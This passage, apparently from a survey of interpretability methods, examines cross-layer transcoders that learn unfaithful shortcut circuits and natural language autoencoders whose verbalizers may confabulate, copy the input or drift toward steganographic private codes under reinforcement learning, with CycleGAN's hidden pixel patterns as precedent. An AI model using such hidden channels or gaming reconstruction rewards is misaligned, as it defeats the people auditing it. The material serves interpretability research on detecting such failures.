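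In the later layers of the 13 transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied, neuron-like latents made up around half of all latent activity. Researchers introduced transcoders largely because individual neurons respond to many unrelated things, yet the part that best matches the layer's local behaviour consists mostly of copies of neurons. The remaining latents could be artefacts of the transcoder, or they could be real features spread thinly over many neurons, which the blurring that Olah describes would make hard to detect. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared only slopes, not the effects of larger interventions. They also found latents for specific two-word phrases that no neuron represented cleanly.

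They also tested an alternative to a transcoder that kept only a layer's most active neurons and passed their combined output through a trained linear map. This version reconstructed the layer's output much less accurately than transcoders did, but it preserved the model's next-token probabilities better. Adding further terms lowered its reconstruction error without improving the predictions. Some of the accuracy a transcoder gains in training may therefore be irrelevant to what the model does.

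### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

A cross-layer transcoder can diverge further from the model's own computation, because a latent in an early layer can write directly to the outputs of later layers. Lange and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, using a network whose weights they set by hand.

The network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 (true) or −1 (false). It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first MLP layer has four neurons:

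e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is true and b is false, e is 1 − (−1) − 1 = 1. If b is true and a is false, f is 1 instead. When a and b are equal, both neurons give 0. The sum e + f is therefore 1 exactly when a XOR b is true, and g + h does the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron,

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1),

which is 1 only if both sums are.

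| Inputs | e + f | g + h | i |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ≠ b and c ≠ d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a ≠ b and c = d | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a = b and c ≠ d | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a = b and c = d | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the nine quantities has its own direction in the residual stream, so the true computation is completely visible. The model computes e, f, g and h from the inputs in the first step, then i from those in the second.

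Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer latents ever activated. The first-layer latents wrote the value of i instead.

The eight first-layer latents in use formed a lookup table. Four corresponded to the four inputs for which the answer is true, and each set the intermediate values and the final answer at once. Each of the other four detected a case in which one XOR was false, and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values. The first four had positive weights for the final answer, and the other four had negative weights. A latent from the first group could also be active on a false input, but latents from the second group then cancelled its contribution.

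In this CLT, the inputs determine i directly, and e, f, g and h play no part. We can test whether the original network works the same way by setting those four values to 0 before its second layer reads them. The neuron then computes ReLU(0 − 1) = 0 on every input, so the network can never output "true". The same change would have no effect in the CLT, because no second-layer latent reads the four values.

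For comparison, Lange and colleagues trained an ordinary transcoder for each layer. These per-layer transcoders also reconstructed everything perfectly, and the second one had learned the real step. It read only e, f, g and h, and activated only when the answer was true. The reconstruction error was the same for the correct and incorrect accounts.

### Why extra decoders are nearly free

The sparsity penalty helps to explain why the CLT skipped the second layer. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, each latent adds

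tanh(c × ‖W‖ × a)

to the penalty, where a is the latent's strength, c is a constant and ‖W‖ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. The function tanh rises almost in proportion to small values and levels off at 1.

When vectors are concatenated, their joint length grows slowly. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers has a joint length of √9 = 3, whereas nine latents that each write such a vector to one layer have a total length of 9. The gap widens because tanh levels off. With c and the strengths equal to 1, the penalty is about 0.995 for the single latent and about 6.9 for the nine separate ones. A TopK CLT limits only the number of active latents, so the extra decoders add no penalty.

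The CLT already needs some first-layer latents to reconstruct e, f, g and h. It uses fewer active latents if these also write i than if it activates another latent in the second layer.

The toy network makes this shortcut unusually easy because it has only two pairs of inputs, and the answer is true for only four combinations of their values. With ten pairs, it would be true for 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A lookup table would need a latent for each, while a two-step network of the same design would need only 21 neurons. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be impractical in larger problems, which could make a CLT more likely to learn the real intermediate steps. However, a CLT for a language model has millions of latents and only has to approximate the steps it skips.

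The most direct remedy they suggest is to add up the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors separately, so that writing to nine layers is penalized about as much as using nine latents. They had not trained a CLT this way. A commenter who had tried it on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how the active latents were distributed over the layers. Another suggestion is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, say five, which would prevent the longest jumps but not the shorter ones.

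### Signs of the same bias in language models

If the argument above is right, CLTs should use more latents in early layers than per-layer transcoders do. Lange and colleagues trained both kinds on GPT-2 small, with about 10,000 latents per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later ones. In the per-layer transcoders, which they trained jointly on the same data, the number was similar in every layer.

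They also traced which layers contributed to Gemma-2-2B's top prediction on several dozen prompts. With a CLT, nearly all of the contribution came from latents in the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders it accumulated steadily through the network. This comparison used publicly available transcoders from two groups, so differences in training may account for some of the contrast.

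*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less lopsided pattern in Qwen3-8B. Its CLT can distribute a fixed total of 360 active latents per token freely across 36 layers. The third layer received 13.8 latents, more than its low reconstruction error would seem to justify, and the last layer received only 0.9. Both figures fit the idea that early latents help reconstruct later layers. But layer 16 received the most latents, 14.4, and across most of the network the allocation followed how hard each layer was to reconstruct.

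A bias toward early layers doesn't prove that a CLT is unfaithful. Networks often carry and strengthen the same information through many layers, and researchers designed CLTs to represent such a chain with one latent. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen latents for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the CLT usefully reduced to latents in the first layer. But the per-layer transcoders also had Copenhagen and Denmark latents that reinforced each other. The CLT didn't show this interaction, so if this also happens in the original model, the CLT misrepresents the model's computation.

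The choice of transcoder can change the whole explanation of a behaviour. Lange and colleagues studied how Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT licence, a standard software licence. Using per-layer transcoders, they found two groups of latents that combined to produce this prediction. One promoted forms of "sell", and the other promoted present-tense verbs in lists of such verbs. Most of the circuit looked like general grammar, with some memorised knowledge of the licence.

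The present-tense group also activated outside this licence, on 11 of 20 newly written prompts with lists of present-tense verbs but on none of 20 controls. When Lange and colleagues pushed these latents in the negative direction, the model wrote "selling" instead of "sell", and the intervention had a similar effect on a licence they had made up. The CLT had no counterpart to the group. Its latents for "sell" drew mainly on early latents for individual words, as if the model had memorised the passage.

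These findings are indirect, because nobody knows the true computation. The steering experiment shows that the present-tense direction can affect the model's output, but the model might still rely on memory without steering. In that case, the CLT would be right, and the per-layer transcoders would have added a step that the model doesn't take. Shabalin and Piotrowski report some independent support for the suspicion about CLTs, which they call preliminary. In two public CLTs, the latents that used their later-layer decoders most tended to resemble neurons least.

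### Whether the steps matter when the outputs agree

The online discussion of the XOR example became a dispute over why faithfulness matters. One commenter asked for inputs on which the CLT and the original model give different outputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. This commenter thought the purpose of a faithful account is to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and that an unfaithful one does harm only if it leads to wrong predictions there. Another noted that a single layer could compute the whole function, and asked whether the difference in computation would matter if a one-layer CLT gave the right output for every input.

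Lange replied that two systems can give the same output for every possible input and still work differently. For example, one might multiply by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. On this view, a CLT that outputs the right products by the wrong method has failed, since its purpose is to show people how the original model computed them.

The commenters' standard is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict outputs, but it is hard to apply. Researchers can check all 16 of the toy network's inputs, but a language model has practically unlimited inputs. Agreement on a test set doesn't show whether the outputs also match on other inputs, and knowing the mechanism is one of the few grounds for extrapolating. The mechanism also matters to anyone who wants to change the network. Cutting the link between the toy network's layers stops it from producing the right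 answer, and a person relying on the CLT would not expect that, however well the CLT's outputs matched the network's before the cut.

### Replacement models and error terms

With real models, even the outputs don't fully match. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of a small 18-layer language model with reconstructions from their largest CLT for that model, which had 10 million latents. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50 per cent of test prompts. They used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded easy cases that would have raised the figure.

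The CLT's average reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent, but errors can build up from layer to layer. Each layer of the replacement model also receives inputs altered by earlier errors, whereas the CLT was trained only on the original model's activations. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that the 50 per cent figure comes from one small model and short texts, and that comparing whole probability distributions might give a different result.

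Agreement can be much higher on narrow tasks. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the same top token as the original 98.7 per cent of the time on the paper's task prompts. The paper infers that transcoder quality can't explain why it found no circuit for one stage of the task in that model. This doesn't follow, because the CLT in the XOR example matched every output without representing the second step at all.

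To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which matches the original exactly. They run the original on the prompt and record the difference between each MLP output and its reconstruction. They add these differences back as constants, called error terms, at every layer and token position. They also hold fixed the original run's normalisation scaling factors and its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others.

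The error terms guarantee the resulting match, so it is not evidence that the latents explain the model's computation. A transcoder with no active latents would also match exactly, because the error terms would then contain every MLP output in full. How much the latents explain depends on how much of the computation passes through them rather than the error terms.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. An arrow from one latent to another has the weight

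strength of the first latent × strength of the connection between them.

Because attention and normalisation are fixed, a latent's total input is the sum of the contributions from its incoming arrows, and the latent activates if this total passes its threshold. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so researchers remove the nodes and arrows with little influence on the output and group latents with similar roles by hand.

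A common measure of such a graph is the replacement score, the share of influence from the prompt to the output that travels only through latents, not error terms. On one example prompt, it was 0.61 for a CLT and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths give higher scores. If a fifth of the influence at every step came from error terms, two-step paths would keep 0.8² = 64 per cent of their influence and four-step paths only 41 per cent. A CLT that skipped real steps would therefore tend to score higher.

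Error terms have no incoming arrows, so a path can't be traced back past one. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the graph couldn't show what led the model to refuse. Fixing the attention patterns also leaves some steps unexplained. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph linked the answer "B" to latents on the correct option but didn't show how the model had picked out that option.

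### Dallas, Texas, Austin

A graph describes the replacement model, so researchers treat it as a hypothesis about the original model and test it by intervening on the original. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic production model. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin".

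In the graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas. These combined with latents for "capital" to activate others that promote the word "Austin". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so it contained both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed one group of latents at a time in the original model by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but had little effect on the group that promotes naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing this capital-naming group made the model output something other than a capital.

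In another test, the researchers took the California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland. In the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. If the model had relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, this swap should not have changed its answer to Sacramento.

In such experiments, the method fixes the MLP outputs at their edited values up to a chosen layer and lets the original model compute the rest. Direct effects on latents before that layer are therefore guaranteed to agree with the graph. Effects that pass through several steps after it can fail to appear, and Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's final answer. Šekrst and Geld similarly argue that in the Sacramento example, the latents belong to the transcoder but the answer comes from the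 original model, so the test is partly independent of the account being tested.

Successes like this one are selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The interventions are also coarse. Researchers usually change whole groups of latents at once, often by more than their normal range, and check whether the effect is in the expected direction, but not whether it has the exact size predicted.

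Ameisen and colleagues made broader checks on their 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, they removed each latent in turn and compared the effect on later latents with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the effects in the same order. They also made the same small changes in the local replacement model and the original, and compared how the activations responded. The responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the similarity fell substantially over further layers.

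Larger CLTs reconstructed the original more accurately, but on this test they matched the direction of the responses slightly less well and their size considerably less well. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation factors cause much of the error in size. If so, the flaw is in the local replacement model as a whole, and the CLT's reconstruction score doesn't measure it.

Interventions on latents can test only the steps a transcoder represents. The CLT for the XOR network had no active second-layer latent to suppress, so suppressing latents would not reveal the missing step. Lange and colleagues recommend cutting the connection between layers in the original network instead and checking whether the behaviour persists. This was easy in their network because every quantity had its own direction. In a language model, researchers would first have to find the direction that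 carries the intermediate result, and the transcoder may have left that result out.

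## Natural language autoencoders: keeping the text readable

Unlike the latents of sparse autoencoders and transcoders, the text of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no labels. But the training loss would allow any text that the reconstructor can decode, even if people can't read it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to use other methods to keep the text readable. In some early runs without these methods, the text became garbled while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose.

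### The round trip

The method uses three copies of one language model. The first copy, called the target, stays unchanged and supplies activations from one layer, which in the Claude models is about two-thirds of the way through. The method rescales each activation to length 1, so the NLA has to reproduce only its direction.

The second copy becomes the verbalizer. Its prompt is a request to describe a vector, with a placeholder token where the vector belongs. The method replaces the placeholder's embedding with the activation, multiplied by a constant that makes it much longer than a typical embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the extra length helps the activation pass through the early layers mostly unchanged. The verbalizer then writes its text one token at a time, drawing each at random from its predicted probabilities, so one activation can produce many different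 texts.

The third copy becomes the reconstructor. It keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from, and its input is the text in a short fixed prompt. A learned linear map with a shift turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction. If h is the original activation, z the sampled text and R(z) the reconstruction, the loss is the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

over many activations and texts.

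Each training step updates both models. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, since the text and the correct activation are both known. The verbalizer can't be trained this way, because its output is a series of separate word choices. A small change in its weights changes the probability of a word, but the error depends on which word it drew. Its training therefore uses reinforcement learning, with the negative squared error as the reward.

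For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used GRPO, which compares several texts for the same activation. If four texts lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, the average is 0.4, so training makes the text with an error of 0.3 more likely and the one with an error of 0.5 less likely.

Chalnev (2026) independently arrived at nearly the same method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. Chalnev's version, for Qwen3-8B, also began with a supervised stage, followed by GRPO with four texts per activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues learned of this work while preparing their paper. They also credit a similar 2023 proposal by Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt.

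### Why the loss does not require English

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, says the researchers consider an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. The earlier code that swapped "cat" and "dog" would also meet that definition.

In the early runs that produced garbled text, the verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a token embedding before training. Its first outputs were therefore nonsense, and nothing in training pushed them toward English. These runs seemed to be going well by the FVE alone.

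Other tests of the round trip have the same weakness. Chalnev reconstructed 1,000 activations from their texts and checked whether each reconstruction was closest to its own original. It was 95.7 per cent of the time. The texts were therefore specific to their activations, but a private code would pass this test too. Chalnev says the result mostly confirms that the round trip works, not that the descriptions are good.

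### The warm start and the penalty on drift

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues solved the problem of garbled text by adding a supervised stage, which they call a warm start, before reinforcement learning. They cut passages at random points and recorded the target's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 summarized each passage by listing the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what came next. The last feature had to describe the very end of the passage. The verbalizer then learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse.

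Claude saw only the passages, so its summaries are guesses about what the activations contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their prompt deliberately "leads the witness" to prepare the verbalizer for its eventual task, and that this introduces unknown biases.

The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps increased the FVE by roughly the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

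The warm start doesn't change the loss function, so a code that swaps "cat" and "dog" would still be as accurate as ordinary English. But once both models use the words normally, the error would rise unless they switched together, so training in small steps is unlikely to produce the swap. Other changes don't raise the error first. If an odd phrase happens to help the reconstructor, reinforcement learning can make it more common straight away.

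A second measure against such drift, the KL penalty, lowers the verbalizer's reward according to the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and those of a reference model. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) and *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) used the warm-started verbalizer as the reference when training their own NLAs. Chalnev used the original language model.

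The penalty doesn't depend on whether the verbalizer is giving a better description or using a private code. Suppose the reference gives two words equal probability at some point, and the verbalizer learns to choose between them based on the activation. This choice conveys one bit of information and adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the divergence. The increase is the same whether the words are "cat" and "dog", used correctly, or "big" and "large", used as a secret signal for something else. The penalty limits how far the verbalizer moves from the reference in total, and the reconstruction reward determines which changes it makes within that limit.

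Staying close to the summaries also preserves their format. The Claude NLAs kept writing short paragraphs with bold headings throughout training. In texts from the public NLA for Gemma 3 12B, *Some observations about NLA explanations* found three parts nearly every time: the kind of document, a quotation from the context with a comment, and a description of the final token. Deleting the first two parts before reconstruction increased the error only a little, while deleting the third increased it much more. The parts that tell a reader most about the document therefore contributed little to the score. The verbalizer may write them mainly because the warm start taught it to.

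### An earlier case: a photograph hidden in a map

An intermediate can look normal and still carry information in a form people don't notice. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found this in CycleGAN, a system that learns to translate between two kinds of image without matched pairs. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned photographs into maps, and another turned maps into photographs. Training penalised any difference between an image and its reconstruction after passing through both networks. Two more networks, called discriminators, checked whether the generated maps and photographs looked real.

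The reconstructed photographs were nearly identical to the originals, even when the originals were not in CycleGAN's training data. One original showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey on the map, but the dots reappeared exactly in the reconstruction. An ordinary map can't contain such details, because many photographs with different roofs and trees correspond to the same map. The first network had stored the details in faint variations between neighbouring pixels, which became visible when Chu and colleagues increased the contrast.

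They then altered the maps to find out what the second network was using. Random noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, changed the reconstruction almost as much as noise of any strength could. Compressing the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. But noise that varied smoothly across the image had little effect, which suggests that most of the information was in the faint pixel pattern and not in the visible map. Chu and colleagues could make nearly any map produce a photograph of their choice by adding a suitable faint pattern.

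CycleGAN's discriminators, like the KL penalty in an NLA, push the intermediate output towards looking normal. CycleGAN's maps did look normal, but people could not see most of the information that the second network used. A fluent NLA text could likewise contain information that its readers miss.

### Tests for a private code

The equivalent of the noise and JPEG tests for text is to change the wording but not the meaning and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the verbalizer's texts, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Most of what the reconstructor uses therefore doesn't depend on the exact wording, the order of the points or the language. This is very different from CycleGAN, and the researchers conclude that there is little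 evidence of steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking ones.

Two other rewrites lowered the FVE substantially, possibly more so late in training. One removed contradictory claims to make the text coherent, and the other compressed it to two or three sentences. Both removed content as well as changing the wording, so the lower FVE is not clear evidence of a code.

An example from Lek and colleagues suggests how contradictions in an NLA's text might help reconstruction. The input said that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's text gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but the surnames share letters with "Grizzell", so a reconstructor might get closer to the right activation by combining them than by relying on any one. If so, the text works as a set of approximate guesses, although it reads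 as a series of statements. Lek and colleagues present the example as a case of false and incoherent writing and don't test this explanation.

A code based on the text's meaning rather than its wording would survive paraphrasing. A paraphrase or a French translation would keep the swap of "cat" and "dog", as well as any invented detail that the two models use as a signal for something else. Reading the text closely may not reveal such a signal, because language models can pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to those traits.

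Losing something important can also lower FVE only slightly, as in the example of the four activations. The tests show that little of the variance depends on wording, but something important still could.

The results also do not guarantee that a code won't appear later. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that reinforcement learning would probably lead to steganography with enough optimisation pressure, though they have not seen this in their runs with a warm start.

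### Copying the input

The verbalizer could also score well by quoting the input. The reconstructor is a copy of the target's early and middle layers, which computed the activation from that input, so it could recompute the activation almost exactly if given the original text. Chalnev points out that this especially rewards the verbalizer for guessing the context. A quotation would be readable and true, but the researcher already has the input and wants to know how the model interpreted it.

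Activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, have a similar problem. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that text inversion explains many of their apparent successes. In text inversion, an oracle can recover the words near the activation and paraphrase them without detecting anything more about the model's state.

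The Claude NLAs sometimes quote whole sentences from the input, but these quotations do not dominate their texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that many inputs are too long to copy in full, because the text has fewer than 500 tokens. However, Bazzani and Mossing found that a much shorter copy would be enough for a good score. They trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on just the last 12 tokens of the input, with no verbalizer, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on new documents. That is within the range that full NLAs reached on other models, although scores for different models and layers are not strictly comparable.

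They made this check after testing an NLA whose verbalizer received the activations from 12 consecutive positions, although the reconstructor still had to reproduce only the last one. This version's texts quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the input, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. The extra activations probably made it easier to work out the words at those positions. The multi-position NLA's FVE was about 0.8, so quotation alone could account for most of its score. The rest of the text may still have helped, since the unexplained variance was about 0.2 with the full text and 0.36 with the 12 tokens.

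Bazzani and Mossing don't consider the copying a major problem at present. The multi-position NLA gave better clues than the ordinary one to the period in which a book was written. It showed no clear difference on their other tests, except that early in training it was worse at revealing a secret word the target had learned to conceal. They trained this version only twice, so they could easily have missed small differences.

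Copying could become more of a problem with longer training. In 12 other runs, Bazzani and Mossing followed the texts over 500 iterations. All their measures of usefulness improved during the first 100. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the texts became worse at indicating a book's period and at naming a plausible method behind the target's answers to mathematics problems. Some other measures kept improving for most of the training. Details useful for reconstruction, such as quotations, may have displaced details more useful to a reader, but the tests don't establish this.

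### Falling writing quality

Even without a private code or wholesale copying, the texts become harder to read during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that writing quality declined steadily, which did not surprise them because they had not explicitly rewarded good writing.

Lek and colleagues saw the same decline when they repeated the method on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. They used a separate language model, without access to the input, to count defects in each text, such as unfinished sentences, contradictions and needless repetition. The number of defects rose as the FVE rose. Later in training, the average text had 0.71 to 1.00 more defects than after the warm start.

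The decline depends partly on the form of the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied a logarithm to the reconstruction error to reduce the influence of rare, very large errors. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower, but the writing was considerably better at the same FVE.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task. Suppose an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, and a text correctly rules out up and down. This halves the possibilities, but left and right still average to zero. The best single guess of length 1 has an expected squared error of 2 with or without the text, so the text doesn't lower the usual loss.

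In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the text together with a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, the text shows which is correct. The verbalizer can therefore earn a reward for narrowing the possibilities even when their average stays the same.

The table gives the average number of writing defects per text for Anthropic's released NLAs, the standard NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained, and Flow-NLA.

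| Model | Released NLA | Standard method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.45 | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.78 | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none | 1.50 | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA's texts were about as useful for answering questions about the input and predicting the target's behaviour. Defects still increased during training, by 0.23 to 0.32 per text, so the new task only slowed the decline. Lek and colleagues caution that differences in how they ran the models may account for part of the improvement. Flow-NLA also has no reward term for clear writing and still relies on the warm start and the KL penalty to keep the text in English.

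## Natural language autoencoders: whether the text is true

An NLA's text can be clear and coherent but wrong. Anyone who has the original input can check claims about it, such as which king a passage mentions, and a claim that fails the check is a confabulation. Researchers care more about claims about the model's own processing, for example that it is planning a rhyme or suspects it is being tested, but they have no document to check those against. Error rates on the checkable claims give a first idea of how much to trust the others.

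### Confabulation in Claude's NLA

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents. Claude Haiku 4.5 then picked out the checkable claims in each text the NLA produced, sorted them by specificity, and judged whether the document supported them. For a passage about Korean history, a claim about the theme might be that it concerns records of the Joseon dynasty, a claim about an entity might be that it mentions King Jungjong, and a claim about a detail might be a supposed quotation. According to figures later reported for this experiment, the documents supported 64 per cent of the claims about themes, 28 per cent of those about entities and 24 per cent of those about details.

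Most of the false claims were still related to the document. In one case, the passage was about Korean historical records, and the text named a Korean chronicle that the passage did not mention.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even though true claims tended to help reconstruction more than false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this by deleting one claim at a time from the texts and recording how much the reconstruction error rose. They also found that deleting a false claim related to the document raised the error more than deleting an unrelated false claim, which may explain why false claims persisted. If a verbalizer can't determine which Joseon king a passage mentions, it may do better by naming one at random than by naming none, since any of them moves the reconstruction towards the right dynasty. Both trends were noisy, so the change in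 error is a poor test of whether any single claim is true.

Repetition is a somewhat better guide to whether a claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each document and found that claims recurring across several positions were more likely to be true. They advise reading the texts for themes and repeated claims. But neighbouring activations are similar, so the verbalizer can also repeat a mistake.

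### More informative and less accurate

Confabulation is more common in the NLAs for open models. Lek and colleagues had a language model split each text into separate assertions and compare them with the source. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released, between 76 and 93 per cent of assertions were contradicted or unsupported. An unsupported assertion is one that the source neither states nor implies, so it isn't necessarily false.

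When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three open models, the share of such assertions rose as reconstruction improved. Nobody has explained why the share rose in the open models but stayed flat in the Claude models. The models, training and judges all differed.

The texts nevertheless became more informative. Lek and colleagues tested this with pairs of sources that share nearly all their words but have different answers to a question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" differ on who lent the book. A separate language model tried to answer the question from the NLA's text for the correct source, then from its text for the other source. Before reinforcement learning, the text for the correct source made the right answer about 2 to 3 times as probable as the other text did, depending on the model. After a few hundred updates, the ratio was between 3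 and 11.

A text can thus correctly identify who lent the book but include a made-up title and town. Flow-NLA confabulated less, but 61 to 73 per cent of its assertions were still contradicted or unsupported, compared with 78 to 84 per cent for the standard method.

### An NLA that learned from false descriptions

In the summer of 2026, researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tested how much the truth of an NLA's text depends on the Claude-written summaries it learns from in the warm start. They trained several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and changed only these summaries.

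They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." to every description. After supervised training, the verbalizer reliably ended its texts with this sentence. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 of about 780 iterations. The sentence is the same for every activation, so it can't help the reconstructor tell them apart, and it uses part of a 150-token limit.

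They then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. One description compared the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. These remarks were harder to separate from the useful content, but after 200 iterations only 0.6 per cent of texts mentioned Carthage. At the end, 2 texts in 1,000 mentioned it, one of them referring to Carthage College, and neither expressed affection for the city.

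False statements that varied with the input lasted much longer. For this experiment, Claude had to find the real features of each passage and write something related but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. It still quoted the passage's last word correctly, as it nearly always did.

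The researchers called a claim "plausible" if it was true of the passage. They avoided "true" because it might suggest that the claim also matched the model's computation, which nobody could check. Claude Opus 4.8 split the texts for 1,000 new passages into claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, with lenient partial credit.

| Descriptions used in the warm start | Reconstructor's FVE after supervised training | Final FVE | Plausible claims after supervised training | Plausible claims at the end |
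|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with nearly the same FVE, although plausible claims were about eleven times as common in one as in the other. Reinforcement learning made plausible claims slightly more common in the NLA that started from false descriptions and much less common in the ordinary one.

One test passage, from a fitness blog, recommended following a set on a squat machine with an exercise against manual resistance, and broke off in the middle of the word "exercise". The next table summarises the two NLAs' texts for this passage.

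| Part of the text | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of document | Marketing for resistance-training equipment for elderly or disabled people | A book on designing exercise programmes for rehabilitation |
| Supposed quotation | An invented sentence about combining lower-body strength with upper-body activities | An invented phrase, "include a general exer" |
| Final token | "exer", probably the start of "exercise routine" | "exer", a cut-off word that needs "routine" or something similar |

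Both texts have roughly the right subject and exactly the right final token, and nearly everything else is invented.

The researchers suggest two explanations for the high score. One is that it comes mostly from quoting the final token correctly. They trained another NLA on only the last paragraph of Claude's descriptions, which is about the final token, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. This fits the earlier finding that deleting the other paragraphs hardly affects the error.

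The other explanation is that the false claims vary with the input in a way the reconstructor can learn. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese origins for crafts and Japanese ones for recipes, the reconstructor can infer from "Portuguese" that the passage is about a craft. This would be a looser version of the code that swaps "cat" and "dog". The run with only the last paragraph shows that the final-token explanation could account for almost the whole score, but the experiments don't rule out that systematic falsehoods also contribute.

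In a quick follow-up, an NLA that was first trained to quote the last 64 tokens of its input also reached 0.67, the same as an ordinary NLA trained alongside it. It never became good at quoting, and instead invented passages in a similar tone that usually ended on the right word.

These experiments used one small model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's setup for that model. Even the ordinary NLA's claims were true far less often than those of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, so the results may not carry over to larger models. But the Opus NLA had a lower FVE, 0.61, so a higher reconstruction score doesn't indicate that one NLA is more truthful than another.

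### Tests that resemble an audit

A text with many false details might still help someone investigating a model. Bazzani and Mossing tested this on Qwen3-8B, in some tests using information that the model doesn't report reliably when asked. They gave it documents and asked for the author's age group, the author's native language or the period when a book was written. They then asked again, giving it only NLA texts made from its own activations on those documents. It answered more accurately from the NLA texts than from the documents under almost all of 32 phrasings of the questions.

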